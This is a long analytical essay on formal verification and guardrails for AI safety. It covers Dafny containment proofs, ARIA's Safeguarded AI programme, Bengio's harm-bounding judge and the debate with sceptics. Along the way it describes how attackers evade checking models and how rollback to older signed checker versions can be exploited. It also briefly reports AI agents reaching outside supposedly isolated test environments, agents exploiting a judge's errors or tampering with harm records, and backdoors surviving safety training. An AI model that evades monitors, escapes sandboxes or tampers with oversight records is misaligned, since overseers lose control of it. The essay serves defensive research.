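A checker that never accepts a false proof therefore cannot verify any such statement, even though infinitely many are true. But these statements are about the length of the shortest program that prints a given prompt, and the proof doesn't connect them to Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy.

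A checker can block every prompt containing the word "bomb", even though there are infinitely many such prompts and it can't prove that no short program prints the most complicated ones. The search in step 3 goes through the forbidden prompts, so it also depends on being able to recognise them. An attacker can get around the rule by writing "explosive device" instead, but this flaw comes from the rule author's choice of words and can be shown without Gödel's theorem.

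If someone found the missing step and showed that some harmful prompts have no proof of harm, that would defeat a checker that blocks only what it can prove harmful. Tegmark and Omohundro's checker instead blocks whatever lacks a proof of safety. Incompleteness makes such a checker less useful, but an attacker would still need a bug in the checker or a mistake in the specification to get past it. Vassilev does not discuss this design.

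A checking model has no such protection, and Vassilev's practical evidence against it is stronger than his theorem. Attackers hide requests in poems and role play, lead up to them over many turns, or draw the forbidden word with typed characters. He cites a public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. Real systems limit prompt length, so a finite list could in principle contain every bad prompt, but he is right that nobody has the resources to go through them all.

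His remedy is to have testers search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare for quick recovery when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. Someone who permanently freezes a checking model can no longer update it when testers find a new attack.

### Updating a checker that nobody may alter

A frozen checker also falls behind as AI improves. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. The checker therefore needs updates, so in practice "unmodifiable" has to mean that nobody can change it secretly or without authority. Attestation exposes secret changes, because changed weights have a different hash. The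 designers still have to decide who may approve a new version, how to withdraw a bad one, and how to stop operators from reinstalling it.

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed procedure for approving updates to the checker's rules. Signers use special computers that stay offline and can be switched off between signings. Each signer's secret key sits in a chip on a USB device and never leaves it. The checker loads new rules only after verifying the signature and the version number. The procedure can also require signatures from any *M* of *N* authorised people. With five of seven, a thief needs five keys, but three signers who refuse or lose their keys can hold up an urgent repair. Whoever holds the keys controls what the checker permits, which is one reason some people oppose compulsory checkers.

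Withdrawing a version is simple in principle because the measurement identifies the exact software, so when someone finds a flaw, users can stop accepting that measurement. But the notice has to reach every device that relies on the checker, and the service stops if no replacement is ready.

Going back to an old version is harder to prevent, because the old version's signature remains valid. Suppose an attacker knows a prompt that fools version 3, and version 4 fixes the fault. An operator could restart the machine with version 3, which is still genuine and correctly signed, and the prompt would work again. Checking version numbers helps only if the checker has a record of version 4, but Schnabl and colleagues' enclaves start each session with empty memory and no permanent storage. The latest version number has to be stored where the operator can't reset it, such as in a hardware counter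 that only goes up, or kept by the person or device that verifies the record. A chatbot user could look up the current measurement each time. A DNA synthesiser would have to do the same automatically, and stop working whenever it couldn't reach an up-to-date list.

### A locked module with written rules

The module that Wang and colleagues want to protect in this way applies rules written in a restricted language without recursion or probabilities, and isn't a trained model. It stands between an AI and the machinery the AI controls. It can replace a forbidden command with a permitted one, which suits machines that can't simply stop when a check fails. If a self-driving car's AI asks for too sharp a turn, for example, the module reduces the steering angle to the maximum for the car's speed.

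They claim that the arrangement holds against an AI with unlimited intelligence and the worst possible intentions. Their proof assumes that:

- the AI and the machinery are on physically separate devices;
- the AI can attack through software and networks but cannot tamper with hardware;
- people can write rules that keep the machinery safe if something fully enforces them;
- each public key matches exactly one private key, verifying a signature reverses the signing, and no two inputs have the same hash.

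The assumptions about keys and hashes imply that the module and rules in use are the ones people signed. The proof also assumes that the module applies the rules correctly, so every command that reaches the machinery obeys them. The third assumption then implies that every such command is acceptable. In their text, Wang and colleagues require only rules that deal with foreseeable risks, but their formula requires much stronger rules, which must produce an acceptable corrected command for every possible command in every state. The proof therefore shows that an AI cannot swap the rules, but it assumes that the rules are good enough. It doesn't include version numbers, so it doesn't rule out a return to older signed rules.

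Unlimited intelligence also doesn't imply unlimited computing power. A large enough quantum computer could forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that Wang and colleagues propose, so designers would then need newer methods.

In their small experiment, GPT-4o-mini, an AI model from 2024, had to find a path across grid maps without entering blocked squares. On its own, it succeeded in 90 per cent of trials on 3×3 maps, 70 per cent on 5×5 and 10 per cent on 7×7. When the module rejected each illegal move and prompted the model for another, it succeeded every time. The third assumption is easy to meet on a grid because the rule about where one may go is exact, but nobody knows how to meet it for a rule against helping a poisoner.

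### A model that bounds the chance of harm

When nobody can write a rule down, safety depends on how good the checking model's judgement is. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a judge that estimates the probability of harm from each proposed action, with a bound on how far it can underestimate that probability. The developer needs data that contains information about harm, but doesn't have to write a safety rule.

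The judge considers many theories of how the world works. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and the judge raises or lowers it according to how well the theory predicts the data. The result is the theory's posterior probability. One theory is true, but nobody knows which. Suppose there are three, and each gives a different probability that some proposed action does harm:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm |
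|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1% |
| B | 0.25 | 4% |
| C | 0.05 | 60% |

The weighted average is 4.7 per cent, so a judge that blocked actions above 10 per cent would allow this one, which would be a bad mistake if C is true. Bengio and colleagues' judge instead uses the harm estimate from the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.02, it keeps all three theories, the estimate is 60 per cent, and it blocks the action. With α = 0.1, it excludes C, the estimate falls to 4 per cent, and it allows the action.

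Their main theorem gives the condition under which this works. Let *P*(τ\*) be the prior probability of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of failure that people will tolerate. If α < δ × *P*(τ\*), with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the judge's estimate, at any time or for any action. If the true theory's prior is 0.2, α = 0.02 gives a confidence of just under 90 per cent.

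A simpler result applies when the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. The judge multiplies each theory's posterior by the chance of harm it predicts and uses the theory with the largest product, which is C in this example. After enough data, that theory's estimate is at least as high as the true risk, but the result gives no figure for how much data is enough.

Both results assume that the true theory is among those the judge considers, with a prior above zero. For the main theorem, whoever chooses α must also know a lower limit on that prior. With a million equally likely theories and a confidence of 99 per cent, α has to be below one in a hundred million. The judge must then take into account some extremely unlikely theories, and a single one that predicts disaster is enough to block an action.

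Bengio and colleagues saw this excessive caution in a simulation of a ten-lever gambling machine that exploded if a payout was too high. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determined the average payouts, so there were 1,024 equally likely theories, and the theorem gives a guarantee only for α below 1/1,024. The judge rejected almost every lever when α was close to zero and allowed frequent explosions when it was close to one. In between, it did about as well as a judge that took the average. Even a judge that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10 per cent per pull. Over 25 pulls at that risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 per cent. The risk limit for each action therefore has to be far lower than the risk people would accept overall.

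They also consider an AI that tampers with the record of harm. A theory that predicts real harm and one that predicts only recorded harm fit the data equally well until someone falsifies the record. For a small enough α, the judge very probably keeps both. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the judge can block the AI's first attempt.

Outside toy problems, nobody can calculate the posteriors exactly, so a neural network would have to approximate them. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio expects the approximation to improve with more computing power, so that better hardware would make the judge safer. He also notes that the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit the judge's errors, an unsolved problem that affects any checking model. Freezing such a judge wouldn't by itself invalidate the theorem, which holds at every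 moment. But the frozen judge would keep giving weight to theories that later evidence could have ruled out, and would block more actions than it needed to.

Bengio founded the non-profit organisation LawZero in 2025 to build a judge of this kind, called Scientist AI. Its central part would predict events without pursuing goals. The predictor's training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns from human writing without adopting the writers' aims, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team under Bengio, argues that such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers, which the training penalises and gives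 the predictor no reason to attempt. The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not deliberate misuse or the isolated honest mistakes that an attacker would look for in a checker.

LawZero has proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, its immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, though its research list includes papers but no released guardrail. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments gave LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026, partly for computing power. If Bengio is right that the judge must match the agent it monitors, a secure version would need an enclave large enough for a leading AI model. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress an 8-billion-weight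 model to run it in theirs.

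## The case for proving only the software around the AI

Nobody can yet prove that a checking model judges meaning well, so some researchers leave meaning out of the guarantee. They assume the worst about the AI and prove properties only of the ordinary software through which it acts. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), for example, treats the language model as an adversary however its developers trained it, and applies the proof at the point where software carries out the model's requests.

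Moon and Varshney develop this view under the name containment verification. They argue that safety training, adversarial testing and monitoring of a model's reasoning all depend on facts about the model that nobody can prove. They cite experiments in which models kept bad behaviour that researchers had planted, even after safety training, and others in which a model's written reasoning did not match how it reached its answer. By contrast, the code that decides whether an agent may open a file is conventional software, and it stays the same when a company installs a more capable model.

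### Proving a rule about one folder

An AI agent runs inside a framework, a program that receives the model's text, turns it into a request and carries the request out. Suppose a rule forbids the agent from writing files outside a folder called /work.

The framework first converts the model's text into a typed action, a request in one of a few fixed forms, such as "write this text to this path" or "stop". Moon and Varshney represent the AI in the verification language Dafny as a procedure that returns an action but contains no code. The proof therefore can't rely on the procedure returning any particular action, so it must hold for every action the type allows.

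The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout a run. Let *W* be the list of paths the framework has written to. The invariant is that every path in *W* lies inside /work.

1. At the start *W* is empty, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose it holds before some step, and the AI returns any action at all. If the action is a write inside /work, the framework performs it and adds the path to *W*. If it is a write outside /work, the framework does nothing. No other action changes *W*. In every case the invariant still holds after the step.

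By induction it holds after any number of steps. An AI that tries a billion forbidden paths gets a billion refusals.

A program could still write a forbidden file and leave it out of *W*. Moon and Varshney therefore state their policy as a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) on the state before a step, the action, the external event the framework produces, and the state afterwards. For the folder rule, Π requires that if *e* is a write, its path is inside /work. A refused action produces an event with no effect.

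The first proof covers an abstract model of the framework, and the working program is more complicated. A refinement proof connects the two. It shows that the program and the model start in matching states, and that for every step the program takes, the model can take a matching step with the same action. It also shows that if the model's step obeys the policy, so does the program's. Every run of the program therefore has a matching run of the model, and since the first proof showed that all the model's runs are safe, the program's runs are safe too. Dafny checks both proofs and compiles the verified program into Python.

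### What people still have to trust

The trusted base here consists of:

- the policy itself;
- the definitions that match the model's states and events to the program's;
- the code that turns the AI's text into a typed action;
- Dafny's verifier and compiler;
- the assumption that every effect the AI can have on the outside world passes through the typed actions, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity.

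The AI, its prompts and its training are not on the list.

Even a rule about a folder can be wrong. Moon and Varshney's rule for reading files, written in Dafny, requires each path to start with the folder's name. On most computers, two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so /work/../private starts with /work but leads outside it. If the paths are plain text and no other code resolves the dots first, the proof would be valid, but the agent could still read files outside the folder.

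Effect exclusivity is the hardest assumption to justify. An agent could get another route to the outside world through faults in the operating system, the Python runtime or the hardware, or through a tool that is too general. If one of the typed actions is "run this command", the agent can do almost anything through an approved action, and the proof guarantees very little. Moon and Varshney accept this and conclude that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow the framework's designers make the interface.

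In 2026, AI agents from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reached outside systems from test environments that people had thought were isolated. A proof about the intended interface would still hold during such an incident, because it does not cover other routes out of the environment. Developers therefore need separate evidence that no other route exists, and their own belief that an environment is isolated is weak evidence.

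Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, which confines the whole process. But engineers have only audited common sandboxes, not proved them correct, and the operating system underneath can have flaws too. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux kernel flaw, disclosed in April 2026 after going unnoticed for nearly a decade, that let a program gain privileges it should not have had.

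They say that a more capable AI does not weaken their guarantee, which is true of the theorem because it covers every possible sequence of typed actions. But a deployed system may be less safe with a more capable AI, which is more likely to find a route that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Two case studies and an empty proof

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines. They believe nobody had formally verified an agent framework this way before. They used two programs built on PocketFlow, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before answering a question.

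AI models wrote the specifications and the proofs, and Dafny checked them. An AI that can see the code may write a specification that only describes what the code does, so even unsafe code would satisfy it. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property. They ran each of the two programs once with the code hidden and once with it visible.

Before the final proof, each specification had to pass three checks. Dafny had to be able to read it, and the proof had to fail both when the researchers emptied the invariant of its content and when an AI inserted a plausible mistake. All four runs passed these checks, and Dafny accepted every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a program. The AI models used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run.

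One of the accepted specifications nevertheless left out an essential rule, that the second program may read only documents on an approved list. The template for the specification had fields only for files and tools. When the code was hidden, the AI recorded each document as a tool call, so the proof did restrict which documents the program could read. With the code visible, the AI correctly stopped classing documents as tools and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule that every tool called must be on the approved list was then true because no calls were recorded, and the proof placed no restriction on documents.

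Moon and Varshney report this failure themselves and propose also checking that each rule applies to something that can actually happen. The failure matters because their approach depends on AI to write specifications faster than people can. Results from two small programs are also weak evidence about larger frameworks. PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action, and Moon and Varshney leave for future work whether the method can handle dozens.

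### Permissions that run out

The folder rule gives the same answer every time, but many useful permissions depend on what has already happened. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language for such permissions. Its core, written and proved in Lean, checks every tool call before it runs.

In the main example, an agent is allowed to send Alice the public parts of a private report once. The core checks that the text came from an approved redaction step, that the address came from a designated directory, and that the agent has not already used its one attempt. A failed attempt counts, because the message may have gone out anyway.

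When permissions are used up as the agent acts, loosening a rule can break a task that used to work. Suppose an agent has two permissions, listed in this order: delete file B once, and delete file A once. The software uses the first permission that fits, so the agent can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission and leaves none for B. The agent can also now delete A twice, which the old rules did not allow.

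Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues use Lean to prove that a proposed rule change still allows every sequence of calls that the old rules allowed. They tested this on 51 changes they wrote themselves. All 21 changes that preserved existing tasks passed, and none of the 30 that broke one did. But a change that passes may still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on emails from one to two preserves every old task but also permits a second email.

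Their system can enforce only the rules that someone thought to write. The first version of the policy for Alice's report checked only the last step, so an attacker's text could satisfy it by going through the redaction step. An extra rule about where the text started fixed this.

A designer can look for some of these omissions before an agent runs. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent's tools in Alloy, a language for searching a design for violations. Each message carries a confidentiality label. Without any policy, Alloy quickly found a case in which private data reached an outside email address. With the policies added, the software could block such flows whatever the agent tried, and needed to consult the user only when a decision might cause a real loss.

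Checking actions at run time can take a lot of compute. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) compared agents with and without a policy check on each proposed action, and found that agents with the check used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens in total. It also counted tasks completed within the rules separately from tasks completed by breaking them. An ordinary success rate adds the two together, which makes an unsafe agent look more useful than it is.

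### ARIA's move from a gatekeeper to a toolkit

The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, run by the British government's research agency ARIA, began with a much broader plan than containment and has since moved towards proving ordinary software. Its original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits.

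The gatekeeper applied the 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI. Adapted versions of leading AI models would help experts build the world model, search for the proofs, and train a controller simple enough to verify. One strand of the programme would build the languages and proof checkers, another would do the machine learning, and a third would test the result in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials.

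Dalrymple also had a political aim. He modelled the major players in AI as choosing whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his model, cooperation becomes a rational choice if the work takes less than about 15 years and meanwhile delivers more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. He thought that at the time people expected it to take 30 years and deliver 3 per cent. He hoped a successful demonstration would change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent.

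In 2025, ARIA invited bids, due by 1 October, for a single £18 million grant to run the whole machine-learning strand, but then abandoned the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the new team was supposed to develop, and that ARIA probably would not have found a bid worth funding. The programme would instead expand its toolkit for writing and checking proofs. His leading idea for a first test was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet for communications they once sent over private wires.

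ARIA later cancelled the next round of applications to physical systems as well. Those projects were meant to show that companies could offer powerful AI through narrow applications with guarantees, which would be much less risky than a general chat service. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available", where "dual-use" means useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Projects already under way in the first phase continue.

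In spring 2026, after almost three years as director, Dalrymple handed the programme to Nora Ammann and became its technical adviser (ARIA, 2026). A revised thesis followed in May. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann repeats the point about faster progress and adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI. The £18 million has gone to the toolkit, which is meant to let many AI agents write software along with machine-checked proofs while people focus on auditing the specifications. The programme's first focus is cybersecurity, partly because earlier verified software withstood determined attacks.

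ARIA's project differs from containment verification because it aims to strengthen systems that anybody's AI might attack, while Moon and Varshney restrict what one's own AI can do. The two projects could still be useful to each other, since a verified firewall would be good evidence that an agent has no unguarded route to the network.

ARIA's change of plan is not evidence that a gatekeeper cannot work, because the agency stopped before testing one and its reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the politics of agreement. ARIA says its belief in the original vision is unchanged, and Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices later. But the cancelled applications would have tested whether proofs can support useful guarantees about the physical world, and that question remains open. Ammann's list of open questions also includes how far the new approach depends on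 AI systems being aligned and reliable, and whether people can assume that leading models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030.

The results ARIA highlights so far are preparatory. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of their processes, and picked out the most promising uses. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test tools.

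For the new focus on security, ARIA opened a £20 million call in May 2026. It plans to give three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which other teams will then attack. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice lists the next proposal deadline as 31 October 2026, and ARIA has said it may make no awards in a given round. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves the later teams little more than a year.

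### How security experts rank formal verification

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rate possible projects in AI security. Frameworks for managing AI agents' permissions ranked third for importance, secure enclaves and related hardware fourth, and formal verification of security properties ninth. Formal verification was not among the ten projects rated most cost-effective.

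The agenda favours properties that do not depend on the content of an AI's output. One is a proven limit on how much data can leave a network. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the limit is a gigabyte a day, copying them out without compression would take about 1,000 days, however the AI disguised the data.

The ranking is imprecise because small changes in the ratings could alter it. Participants at a 14-person workshop rated each project's importance on a five-point scale, and Gekker and colleagues converted a rating of 4 into 10 points and a rating of 5 into 100. If one participant had changed a rating from 4 to 5, that project's average would have risen by about six points. Formal verification averaged 35 points and permission frameworks 46, so two such changes would have brought formal verification at least level with permission frameworks.

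To measure cost-effectiveness, Gekker and colleagues divided importance by the effort required and by one more than the number of existing projects. Formal verification scored 0.03, compared with 2.29 for an online library of security resources. Permission frameworks also scored 0.03 and enclaves 0.02, so the formula gave low scores to ambitious engineering in general. The scores reflect the effort that experts expected at the time, and Gekker and colleagues think AI that writes code could greatly reduce that effort for verification. One of them co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents, and they disclose that their recommendations on agents, including this one, could benefit the company.

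### Permission and meaning

Suppose an agent is allowed to read a folder of medical papers and write one file in /work. It reads the papers and writes a summary that recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. It has stayed within its permissions, and the proof is still valid. The same would be true if it wrote a false financial report or a design for a poison.

This gap is almost the whole problem for a chatbot, because its only effect on the world may be to show text to a user, and a policy that permits this permits any text. Moon and Varshney suggest covering content by adding statistical estimates of how often a model breaks content rules, but they leave a formal way of combining these estimates with their guarantee for later work.

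Designers can let the framework check a little of an action's meaning by restricting what the agent can return. If an agent that controls an insulin pump can return only a number of units, the framework can enforce a maximum dose, though the medical judgement behind that maximum stays unproved.

A permitted output can also take effect later, outside the framework. A programmer may run code that an agent left in its folder, and the code then has the programmer's permissions. Requiring human approval helps only if the person reads carefully, and Gekker and colleagues expect reviewers to tire of constant requests and approve them automatically. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues can make the software confirm that a person approved the exact message to Alice, but they have to trust that person to notice if the message is false.

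## The case that proofs cannot guarantee safety in the real world

Technical sceptics doubt that anyone can prove what an AI's output will do once it leaves the software, though they accept that people can prove things about software itself. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that drones don't come with proofs that they cannot crash, nor DNA synthesisers with proofs that they cannot make smallpox. Such proofs would be very valuable even without AI, and Dickson argues that engineers would already have produced several if they were anywhere near practical.

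### Three rules for a DNA synthesiser

Suppose an AI proposes a DNA sequence *s*, and a checker must decide whether a machine may make it. An easy rule uses a list *L* of known dangerous sequences:

*s* ∉ *L*

A proof can establish that the machine obeys this rule. A much more ambitious rule is that *s* cannot harm a human:

Harm(*s*, *u*, *p*, *e*) = 0 for every use *u*, person *p* and environment *e*

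Here Harm equals 1 if using the sequence in that way and in those surroundings harms that person, and 0 otherwise. To prove that Harm is always 0, someone has to define harm, model how bodies respond, and decide which uses, people and environments to include.

Sceptics and advocates disagree about which rule the advocates proposed. Tegmark and Omohundro stated the ambitious rule when they wrote that a biochemical design AI would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues list a synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens as an early target, but they also give an example whose specification rejects any sequence that people could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health. A commenter on Dickson's essay accuses him of attacking a straw man, because checking for certain pathogens doesn't require simulating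 bodies. That is a fair criticism only if the proposal is limited to the early target.

Nora Ammann answers Dickson and other sceptics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In a comment under her article, Omohundro denies that he and Tegmark wanted an automatic system to decide which sequences are safe. They assume a list *A* of approved sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up, and the machine makes only what is on it:

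*s* ∈ *A*

Again, a proof can show that the machine obeys the list, but not that the board judged correctly. In his reply, Omohundro therefore leaves the ambitious rule undefended and replaces it with one the sceptics have less reason to dispute.

### A proof about a model

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify that software bugs would not make the lander fail. The proof didn't cover the descent or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed, with software accounting for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

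Advocates of guaranteed safe AI hope to extend proofs to the real world by using a world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that somebody must then show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, would rather list the possible dangers and examine each one directly.

Ammann replies that a model can support a guarantee without being exact. Let *R*(*s*) be the set of outcomes that could follow from making *s*, and *M*(*s*) the set that the model allows. The model is sound if *M*(*s*) includes every outcome that could follow, or *R*(*s*) ⊆ *M*(*s*). If *M*(*s*) then contains no harmful outcome, neither does *R*(*s*). For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be sound.

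This answers the complaint that every model is inaccurate, but it doesn't show that any particular model is sound. That is a claim about the world and needs evidence from experiments. A sound model can also be useless. If *M*(*s*) contains every conceivable outcome, the model is sound, but the checker blocks everything. In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that people can build models that are both sound and informative. He was offered co-authorship of the 2024 paper but doesn't believe its core claims.

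Another commenter on Dickson's essay mentions ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers proved part of its behaviour correct and examined other cases in simulation, assuming that aircraft respond properly to its instructions and have no mechanical faults. So proofs about physical motion do exist, contrary to Dickson's broadest claim, but they rely on the kind of assumption he distrusts.

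Ammann also relies on the 2024 paper's plan for monitoring and a backup system. Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model of the world is right, and monitoring tests whether it is. But a warning can come too late, as with the insulin meter. A grid controller can hand over to a backup when its readings drift, but the first sign that the model is wrong about DNA might be someone getting sick.

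Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method rests on assumptions, and that theirs at least states them. This is a good reply to someone who prefers testing, but it doesn't justify calling the result a guarantee about the world.

One version of the objection applies even to the simple list rule. Dickson notes that a proof about a machine's design may not describe the actual machine, which could have a manufacturing defect or a back door. Ammann would use cryptography to tie the proof to the machine, but this works only if people can trust the hardware.

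### Models of bodies and people

Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains about 26,000 periods of 20 minutes. Even if human cells were as simple, simulating one body for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

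Omohundro answers that physicists already know the laws governing everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has precise models based on those laws. A critic in the same discussion objects that engineers usually get these models from measurements, because nobody can calculate from basic physics how most materials behave. A measured model can be very good, but its accuracy rests on evidence rather than proof.

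Ammann has a better reply. She argues that the checker can rule out human infection by showing that nothing a virus encodes could get it into a human cell, which doesn't require simulating a body. The checker would then have a long but finite list of molecular interactions to examine, each in a tiny patch of cell surface. Ammann admits that her full plan for protecting against dangerous sequences is beyond current capabilities.

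Her entry rule answers Dickson's claim that only a whole-body simulation would be enough. But it also narrows what the proof guarantees, because infection is only one of the ways a sequence can cause harm.

Ammann argues that a rough model can be good enough, citing a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber hitting the ball, and three extra simulated springs represented it well enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges that this model had no certified limit on its error. A robot that misjudges a ball loses a point, so its designers could accept errors that nobody would accept in a DNA checker.

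People are even harder to model than bodies. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and readable, since such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest modelling the set of actions people might take instead of predicting which ones they will take. This approach suits a power grid. A designer doesn't know when a household will switch on its oven, but the fuse limits how much current the household can draw, so a verifier can cover every case up to that limit.

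For DNA, the set has to contain the possible uses of a sequence. If it includes everything a hostile expert might do, the proof must cover methods that nobody has thought of yet, but leaving out hostile uses would exclude what people fear most. One of Dickson's commenters describes a similar problem in software, where a program sends ordinary requests to a database elsewhere on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown flaw. To prove that the program breaks nothing, its author would have to describe every flaw in every system it might reach. A set of behaviours therefore answers the objection where physical limits restrict what people can do, but elsewhere the designer still has to decide what belongs in the set.

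A reader asked Ammann how anyone could build such a set for human psychology. Another reader suggested limiting how many bits of information an AI may send to people, but admitted that nobody knows a safe number. Ammann's article excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

### An unknown starting state

Even a perfect model needs data about the initial state of whatever it models. Dickson cites a team at Google that finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain in 2024. The work took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes, and people would still have to correct the map's errors by hand.

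Ammann replies that only an exact prediction needs complete data. Omohundro's example of a weight on a spring, from the discussion of Dickson's essay, shows why. If the spring has stiffness *k* and the weight has mass *m*, speed *v* and distance *x* from its resting point, the total energy is

½*kx*² + ½*mv*²

Without friction or outside forces, this energy never changes. If a rough measurement shows that it is at most *E*, then ½*kx*² can never exceed *E*, so the weight never moves further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point. For a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of at most 1 joule, the limit is 10 centimetres. This limit holds however long the weight keeps moving, and nobody has to measure the weight's exact position or simulate its path to find it.

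This answers the objection for systems in which something keeps the outcome within limits, but other systems magnify small differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have a disease and that each case leads to between 0.9 and 1.1 new cases on average, depending on how people behave. After 50 rounds of infection, there could be anywhere from 5 to about 117,000 new cases. That range is sound, but it is too wide for a checker to tell whether the outbreak will die out.

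Ammann's entry rule avoids this calculation because it concerns only whether an infection can begin. But the proof must still hold for every person *p*, and people's cells differ, so the model would need limits wide enough to include people no researcher has examined.

Ammann also defends guarantees that last only a short time. In one design she describes, an advanced controller runs the system and a simpler, more cautious one is ready to take over. The verifier only has to show that, for the next two steps or so, the system will stay in a state from which the cautious controller can recover. That may be enough for a power grid. But no controller can reliably bring back a pathogen once it has left the laboratory, so a proof about DNA synthesis has to cover the later consequences before the machine makes anything.

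### Defining harm

Suppose a gene therapy cures most patients but seriously injures a few. Whether it counts as harmful depends on how ill the patients were, what risks they accepted and what else doctors could offer. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and would often define safety separately for each setting. The designers of a self-driving car can define a collision precisely, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. This solves the problem of vagueness for collisions, but medicine has no equally simple event that a specification could forbid.

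A specification could instead limit the probability of a specific harm. Ammann stresses that guaranteed safe AI allows such limits and doesn't promise certainty. Dickson considers a limit of 1 per cent uninteresting for a machine that might make a biological weapon. He is right about that figure, because someone who makes 300 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance, has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But if the limit were one in a billion per attempt, the same 300 attempts would have at most about a 3 in 10 million chance of producing a success.

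The limit also has to hold for each sequence separately. If a checker wrongly approves one sequence in a billion, its average error rate is tiny, but anyone who finds that sequence can order it repeatedly.

Nobody can define harm exactly, so designers will often use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy can fail when a capable system optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose one in a million of the sequences that pass a checker is dangerous. A designer who picks a passing sequence at random runs a one-in-a-million risk, but a hostile AI that can recognise the dangerous ones and looks through ten million random passing sequences is almost certain to find at least one.

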